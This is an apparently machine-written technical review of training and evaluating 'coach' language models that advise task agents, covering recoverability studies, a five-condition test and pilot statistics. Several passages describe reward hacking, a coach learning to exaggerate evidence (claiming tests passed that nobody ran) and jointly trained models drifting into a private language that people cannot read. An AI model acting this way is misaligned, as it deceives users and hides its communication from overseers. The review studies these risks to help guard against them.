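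In an online shopping test with another model, the benefit of helpful plans fell from 10.4 points to 2.8 after imitation training, and reinforcement learning did not restore it. Developers should therefore include good advice in training, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did.

The training did affect how the model treated other sources of information. Wang and colleagues had four copies of the mathematics model exchange messages over 150 rounds. Before training, messages from other copies led to two corrections and two new mistakes. After imitation, they led to 11 corrections and one new mistake, and after reinforcement learning, to five corrections and three new mistakes. Of their tests, this one is the closest to coaching, but the counts are small, and the other copies had received the same training.

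### How ordinary training affects recoverability

A developer can also unintentionally make a task model worse at handling outside text. The models that Li and Goyal tested varied greatly in recoverability, but they also differed in size, data and training methods. To find out what affected recoverability, Li and Goyal trained small Qwen2.5 models and changed one part of the training at a time.

In the first experiment, small models learned to imitate mathematics solutions from one of three larger models, AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. Their ordinary mathematics scores were similar, but those that learned from AM-Thinking-32B had significantly lower recoverability. AM-Thinking-32B has the same weakness, so the small models seem to have acquired it by imitation. Every solution they learned from was correct, so checking the answers in training data would not reveal this problem.

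Li and Goyal then took two of the models with low recoverability and continued their training with GRPO. Recoverability rose by 15.3% to 28.9%, mathematics scores by 5.4% to 7.6%, and guidability by 8.3% to 8.7%. This closed the gap with the models that had learned from QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. Reinforcement learning may have helped because it lets a model go wrong and rewards it for recovering, whereas imitation shows it only successful reasoning. Li and Goyal did not test this explanation, and they chose models with plenty of room to improve.

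In the same study, training on 600 to 817 carefully selected examples did not always produce lower recoverability than training on 8,000 or more, but the results were erratic. Versions of the same model saved at different points in training could have similar mathematics scores but very different recoverability. Developers should therefore measure recoverability for each saved version.

### A coach that is needed only during training

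A coach can also help to train the task model and then leave it to work alone. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, developed this approach for open-ended tasks such as writing a travel guide, where no program can check the answer. Developers usually have a judge model score each response from 1 to 10 and train on the score, which discards the judge's reasons. The new method, published in July 2026, keeps them in four steps:

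1. The task model writes a response.
2. The coach assesses it against a checklist and writes general lessons, such as to support abstract claims with concrete details.
3. A second copy of the task model, the teacher, reads these lessons. Software calculates the probabilities that the teacher gives to possible next tokens at each point in the response.
4. Training moves the task model's own probabilities towards the teacher's, without showing it the lessons.

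The task model gradually learns to write as though it had read the lessons. In the date example, a lesson might be to check a test's settings before rewriting the code it tests. If the training worked, the task model would do this without a reminder.

Qwen3-8B scored 78.1 on new requests before training, 79.2 after training on scores from a frozen copy of itself, and 80.0 after training on lessons from such a copy. On WildBench, the corresponding results were 17.6, 18.4 and 21.8. With GPT-4o as the judge or coach, training on lessons did better than training on scores on four of five tests. GPT-4o also wrote the checklists and scored the final responses, but Ye and colleagues report the same trends with a stronger evaluator.

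They attribute the advantage to the amount of information in the feedback. A score from 1 to 10 can carry at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens of text could in theory carry about 17,600 bits. They caution that most of this capacity may not be useful.

Another of their experiments suggests that the coach's comments on the response matter less than this comparison implies. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, improved from 64.8 to 68.6 with the coach's lessons and to 68.1 when the teacher saw only the checklist, without comments on the response. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the checklist. The lessons had a clearer advantage in preserving other skills. Accuracy on a separate test of following instructions was 68.0% before training, 68.8% with the lessons and 65.6% with only the checklist.

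Training on scores produced larger gains on the requests used in training but smaller gains on new ones. This is a sign of reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. Lessons seem to reduce the problem, but Ye and colleagues warn that a biased feedback model can still cause it.

Training can also make the task model forget skills it already had. When the newly trained task model replaced the teacher after each pass through the data, Qwen3-8B's score on new requests rose from 80.0 to 80.7, but its accuracy on the instruction test fell from 83.1% to 74.9%. Mixing in general training examples brought that accuracy back up to 79.9% without lowering the score on new requests. Mistaken lessons are also harder to undo than mistaken messages, which the developer can delete from the context.

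### Useful advice that is not true

Advisor Models and *Learning to Coach* reward advice for its results, whether or not it is true. In the date example, a coach that suggested adding a day to every date would earn the full reward, because the test would pass. A second test with a midday time stamp would fail, because the program would return the following day. For coding tasks, the developer should therefore calculate the reward from tests that neither model can see.

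Advice that leads to a correct solution can still contain false statements. If a task model is hard to persuade, a coach might learn to exaggerate its evidence, for example by claiming that the parser has passed tests that nobody ran. When the false claim gets the task model to open the settings, the reward reinforces that claim along with the useful suggestion. Experiments with human ratings have found a related effect, in which models became better at convincing people without becoming more accurate.

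Asawa and colleagues' examples show how unsupported claims can survive training. In one test, the coach had to learn from rewards alone how long a review each reader wanted. At first it invented preferences, but after training it correctly asked for a 1,000-word review for a reader named Alex. It also claimed that Alex liked detailed analysis, although the only preference in the test was length. Training corrected the claim about length because the reward depended on it, but nothing in the reward penalized the other claim.

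The developer could discourage false claims by reducing the reward for any quotation that is not in the transcript. They could also include silence among the eight candidate messages in GRPO so that the coach learns when to say nothing.

### Training both models together

Joint training could help because a coach's advice becomes outdated as the task model improves. It also creates new risks, which researchers have hardly measured in coaching pairs.

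The first problem is that the task model may learn to trust the coach too little or too much. If the coach gives poor advice early in training, the task model may learn to ignore it. All eight messages would then lead to much the same result, so the coach would stop learning. If the coach is nearly always right, the task model may learn to follow its advice without checking it. The developer can reduce both risks by training one model at a time while the other stays frozen, and by giving the task model a mixture of good and deliberately bad advice.

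The second is that the models may develop a private language. In earlier experiments, agents that learned together on a shared task sometimes drifted away from ordinary English, because the reward depended on whether they understood each other, not on whether people could understand them. In the date example, "tz" could come to mean "open the settings, switch to UTC and leave the parser alone", and a person reading the log couldn't tell that from the two letters.

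A frozen task model limits this drift because its understanding of language is fixed. After training, Chen and colleagues' coach wrote shorter notes that the task model could continue from more naturally, but such changes do not by themselves make notes unreadable. Asawa and colleagues' coach for review lengths was trained with GPT-4o mini, but it also raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.433 to 0.836 out of 1. The two models come from different companies, so the advice was evidently not in a code that only GPT-4o mini could read.

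A developer who trains both models can use the same kind of test, giving the coach's messages to a model that took no part in the training. If the advice helps only the coach's usual partner, people should read a sample of the messages to find out whether the coach has adapted to that model's weaknesses or started using wording that only that model understands. Developers can also penalise the coach during training for writing too differently from how it originally did. This makes a private language less likely, but the coach can still give false advice in clear English.

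## Testing the pair before and during use

If an agent fixes more bugs with a coach than without one, the advice may have helped, but so might the pause or the extra attempt that came with it. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, measured how much models improve just by trying again. The models had up to ten attempts at each problem, with no feedback, their own feedback or feedback from a separate teacher model. On olympiad mathematics, accuracy rose by 20.7 percentage points without feedback and by 36.9 with the best teacher. Across four tests, trying again without feedback produced 43–56% of the best teacher's gain.

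The comparison is biased in both directions. The researchers chose the best teacher for each model after seeing the results, which overstates the benefit of feedback. But a model got another attempt only after a wrong answer, so each new attempt revealed that the previous answer was wrong, which a coach usually doesn't know for certain.

### The five-condition test

A developer can separate these explanations by running the same tasks under five conditions.

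| Condition | Message in the date example | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No coach | None | The agent would have fixed the test anyway |
| Pause | "Look again at your work before you continue." | Any interruption would have helped as much |
| Correct advice | "The test's settings use New York time, but the expected date is in UTC." | The coach fails because the agent cannot use good advice |
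| Fluent wrong advice | "The parser counts hour zero as part of the previous day." | The agent follows anything that sounds expert |
| Advice for another task | "The price column holds text, so the totals sort in the wrong order." | Any specific advice would have prompted a useful rethink |

The test has six steps:

1. Choose tasks similar to the pair's future work, each with a reliable way to check the result. Include tasks that the task model usually solves, because only those can reveal disruptions.
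2. Run the task model on each task and save its state at the point where the coach would speak.
3. Write one correct and one wrong message for each task, with the same length, tone and confidence. For the fifth condition, use the correct message from a different task.
4. Restart the task model from the saved point under each condition, with the same settings and step limit.
5. Record whether it acted on the message and whether the task succeeded. Whoever judges this should not know the condition.
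6. Repeat the test with messages from the real coach.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 50% of runs with no coach, 56% with the pause, 76% with correct advice, 34% with wrong advice and 55% with advice for another task. Correct advice adds 26 points, of which 6 come from the pause and 20 from the content. Advice for another task does no better than the pause, so the advice has to fit the task. If the agent had succeeded in only 57% of runs with correct advice, a better coach would hardly help, and the developer should work on the task model or the form of the message.

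The pause has to be neutral. The generic message in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) would be unsuitable here because it begins "Your solution contains errors". The developer should also send the pause in runs that are going well.

The wrong advice should include mistakes that the task model tends to make itself. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) sampled models' unaided answers to arithmetic problems, then showed the models wrong answers. Gemma 4 31B adopted its own most common wrong answer 65.4% of the time, but it adopted similar wrong answers that it had not produced just 6.4% of the time. In the date example, a false claim about the parser is therefore a harder test than one about an outdated software library. A test that used only arbitrary mistakes would greatly understate the risk that the task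 model follows wrong advice.

Test messages should also reach the task model through the same channel as the real coach's messages. In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests, all nine models adopted more wrong answers when a tool supplied them than when a user did. Models are trained to be wary of instructions in tool results, but that wariness apparently does not extend to factual claims.

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a similar test on six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5. The agents had to find a safe download, choose an online bargain or select a code change, with no advice, helpful advice or deliberately harmful advice. On average, helpful advice raised success by 19.9 points and harmful advice lowered it by 40.6 points. There were only four to ten tasks of each kind. The study had no comparison condition with a pause or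 unrelated advice, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the content of the advice.

### Measuring acceptance

Acceptance of correct advice is the share of correct messages that the task model acts on. Acceptance of wrong advice is the same share for wrong messages, and the gap is the first minus the second. The developer should decide in advance what counts as acting on each message and check how often the task model does the same thing without a coach. If the task model edits the parser's treatment of hour zero in 40% of uncoached runs, and in 50% of runs where the coach wrongly advises that edit, the advice had little influence.

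Suppose model A accepts 80% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice, while model B accepts 60% and 10%. A uses more good advice, but the gap between its two acceptance rates is 20 points, compared with 50 for B. If half of 100 messages are correct, A accepts 40 correct and 30 wrong ones, so 57% of the advice it follows is correct. B accepts 30 correct and 5 wrong ones, which raises the share to 86%.

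The table counts right decisions per 100 messages, where a right decision is accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice.

| Share of advice that is correct | Model A (80% and 60%) | Model B (60% and 10%) | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 75 | 50 |
| 70% | 68 | 69 | 70 |
| 90% | 76 | 63 | 90 |

A is never the best choice, because B does better until about 71% of the advice is correct, and accepting all advice does better than A from about 67%. When the coach is very reliable, A beats B only because it accepts more advice, both correct and incorrect, and accepting all of it would do better still.

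Measuring only one of the two rates can easily mislead a developer. Robinson and colleagues warned the agent that the advice might be manipulative and told it to follow the advice only if it seemed correct. This raised success under harmful advice by 18.1 points but lowered it under helpful advice by 15.6, so a test with only harmful advice would have made the warning look like a clear improvement.

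Testers also have to compare acceptance of advice with success, because wrong advice can lead to a right answer. Kawada and Kellis found that hinting at a wrong answer close to the right one raised models' success rate from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems they almost never solved alone, but cut it from 76.3% to 22.4% on problems they usually solved.

A wide gap shows that the task model can distinguish good advice from bad, but not that it takes the coach's record into account. To test this, the developer can send the same message after a history of good advice and again after a history of bad advice. Chu and Huang used 36 pairs of histories, only some of which should have changed the model's decision. Claude Sonnet 5 changed or kept its decision correctly in every pair, but made the best choice under both histories in only 86.1% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice under both in every pair.

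### What a pilot of 50 tasks can show

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the coach, before deploying it. Suppose the task model solves 30 of 50 tasks alone. With the coach, it solves 3 of the tasks it had failed but fails 9 it had solved, so it solves 24 in total and the success rate falls from 60% to 48%.

McNemar's exact test for paired results measures how easily chance could explain this. It uses only the 12 tasks whose result changed. If the coach had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to be a recovery or a disruption. The probability of three or fewer recoveries in 12 would then be 299/4,096, or 0.073. Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives p = 0.146.

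A coach that does no harm on average would produce a split at least as uneven as 3 recoveries to 9 disruptions about 15% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the pilot does not show that the coach is harmful. It also does not show that the coach is safe, because the 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate runs from about −25 to +1 percentage points. The recovery and disruption rates are even less certain. Recovering 3 of 20 tasks is compatible with a true rate of 3% to 38%, and disrupting 9 of 30 with a true rate of 15% to 49%.

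The developer can decide what to do without settling the statistical question. A coach is worth using only if it improves results enough to justify its cost, and there is no sign that this one does. The developer should therefore leave it off and read the nine disrupted runs, which may share a cause that is easy to fix, such as messages that arrive in the first two steps.

Some tasks also change result without any coach, because a language model's output varies from run to run. In one round of 100 question-answering tasks with Qwen-3-8B, Vasudev and colleagues counted 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions. They estimated that keeping the better of two unaided runs would gain 11 points, which implies that about 11 tasks would have switched in each direction without a coach, although another analysis in the paper suggests fewer. Random switching largely cancels out in the overall change, but it inflates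 both the recovery rate and the disruption rate. The developer can measure it by running the tasks twice without the coach.

A pilot of 50 can still reveal severe harm, such as the loss of about 26 points that Vasudev and colleagues saw with MiniMax-M2.1, or show that messages never reach the task model. It can also reveal large differences in acceptance. If the agent accepts 30 of 50 correct messages and 5 of 50 wrong ones, the 95% intervals for the two rates, about 45–74% and 3–22%, do not overlap. But a pilot of this size is too small to confirm the gain of a few points that a good coach might bring.

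To choose a larger size, the developer can use the approximation

number of tasks ≈ 8·s/δ²

where s is the share of tasks whose result changes in either direction and δ is the smallest change in success worth detecting. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size at the 5% level. In the pilot, s is 12/50, or 0.24. Detecting a change of 12 points would take about 130 tasks, while a change of 6 points would take about 530. Halving the change quadruples the number of tasks.

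Repeating each task reduces random variation but does not make the sample of tasks more diverse. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that, with three runs per task, detecting a change of about 12 points takes 30 tasks, detecting 5 points takes 100, and detecting 4 points takes 202. The analysis should treat all runs of one task as a group. The developer should set the number of tasks in advance, because adding tasks until the result looks significant produces false findings. A pilot on answering questions may reveal little about writing code, and Vasudev and colleagues warn against applying its rates to a different kind of work.

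### Tracing a problem to its cause

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| The task model ignores advice | It does not accept the advice, or cannot carry it out | Give it the same fact in the user turn, then the exact fix |
| It obeys every suggestion | It cannot judge advice, or does not use its judgement | Ask it to assess the advice in a separate session |
| It abandons correct work | The interruption, or the content of the message | Compare the pause with the wrong advice |
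| The coach repeats the task model's error | It copied the reasoning, or has the same blind spot | Remove the agent's commentary from what the coach reads |
| The task model never consults the coach | It does not notice that it needs help, or help would not make a difference | Force one consultation at a fixed step |

The second symptom may be the most surprising, because a task model can recognise bad advice and follow it anyway. On a scale from −1 to 1, models in Robinson and colleagues' tests gave an average rating of −0.47 to actions recommended by harmful advisors and 0.54 to those recommended by helpful ones. Kawada and Kellis found the same pattern in logic puzzles, where models adopted 93–100% of the wrong answers they had rejected when asked only to check them. If the task model rejects the bad advice when assessing it in a separate session, the developer can require that assessment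 and have software block advice that fails it.

Robinson and colleagues built a version of this. Their software obtains the agent's own choice and its rating of the advised action in separate sessions, then weighs the agent's choice against the advised action using an estimate of the advisor's usefulness. This raised success by 36.4 points when the advice was harmful, twice as much as the warning did, but lowered it by 17.2 points when the advice was helpful.

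When an agent seems to ignore advice and repeats a failed action, the way the failure is recorded in its context may be part of the cause. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models of up to 1.7 billion parameters that had just made a failed tool call. The probability of repeating the call, out of four options, rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the call and its error message entered the context. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement left most of the effect in place, so the text of the call mattered more than what was said about it. Describing the failure without quoting the call removed 76% of the effect. Larger models may behave differently, but a coach can avoid the risk by not quoting the failed code.

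If the pause causes as many disruptions as the wrong advice, improving the advice will not solve the problem, and the coach should speak less often or later. If only the wrong advice causes them, the coach needs to be more accurate or the task model more selective. In the fourth row, an error that remains after the agent's commentary is removed probably comes from a shared blind spot, so a different model or new evidence is more likely to help than a new prompt.

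### What AI code reviewers' records show

Tests use tasks the developer has chosen, so the pair also needs monitoring in real use. Published data on coaches in use are scarce, but AI code reviewers do a similar job. They comment on a proposed change to a program, usually after the author has finished it, and the author decides how to respond.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI reports that authors within the company change their code after 52.7% of the comments made by its own reviewer. More than 80% of reactions to the comments are positive, though the people who react may not be typical.

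The reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to a code change, compared with 53% for code written by people. It also missed more of the known bugs in Codex's code than in people's. Correlated errors between the two roles would produce this pattern, but the two kinds of code may also differ in difficulty. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both.

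They deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs in order to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. Their rule is to maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worthwhile if its chance of being correct is above 37.5%. For a coach, the time wasted by a false alarm should include disruption of work that was going well. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole code base and run code. This is a reason to let a coach check its claims before sending them.

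Each company counts something different, so their figures are hard to compare. The table adds two figures cited by Alenezi (2026) in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* and one from *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026).

| System | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code reviewer | Comments that led to a code change | 52.7% |
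| Automated reviewer at Beko | Automated comments resolved | 73.8% |
| Google's AutoCommenter | Comments resolved (estimate) | About 40% |
| Google's suggested edits | All reviewers' comments that authors addressed by applying an AI edit | 7.5% |

None of these figures measures the share of comments that were correct, because an author may follow a mistaken comment to get their code approved or skip a correct one because it is trivial. So the 47.3% of OpenAI's comments that led to no change is not a false-alarm rate.

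Even a change in the right place may not fix the problem. Alenezi simulated the histories of 441 review comments to compare ways of deciding whether each problem was gone. A rule that counted a comment as resolved once the relevant lines had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem remained. Stopping after the first successful check missed every problem that later came back. The programs were small and artificial, so real rates may differ. The same mistake is easy to make with a coach. If the agent changes the time zone and later restores the old settings file, the log would still show that it took the advice.

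### Monitoring a coach in use

For each message, the developer should log what the coach had read, what it sent, the task model's next few actions, the final result and the versions of both models. The most important figures from this log are the share of messages that the task model acted on and the share that proved right. If the task model acts on 90% of messages but only half prove right, the coach is causing mistakes. Most of the coach's work is wasted if nearly all its messages prove right but the task model acts on only 20% of them.

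A language model can help sort the log. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) used one to judge whether authors had addressed comments from 16 review tools on GitHub, and its judgements closely matched people's. Final tests and human review of a random sample can establish which messages were right. The sample should include messages that the task model ignored and tasks on which the coach sent no messages. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety, and a coach that sends no messages can create the same false confidence.

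The log does not show what would have happened without the coach. To find out, the developer can withhold the coach's messages in a random 5–10% of low-risk tasks and record what it would have sent. If these tasks begin to succeed as often as coached low-risk tasks, the coach is no longer worth running.

After changing either model, the developer should run a new pilot and repeat the five-condition test. In Kawada and Kellis's tests, Llama 3.3 70B used a quick arithmetic check to reject some wrong tool results, while Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model of the same size, hardly did so. A better coach may not produce better results. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), larger critics wrote better critiques, but the revised answers improved little on average. Larger task models used the critiques better and improved more. The developer should keep a fixed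 set of test tasks out of training so that results stay comparable between versions. Tasks that the new task model always solves should be replaced, since they can no longer show a recovery.
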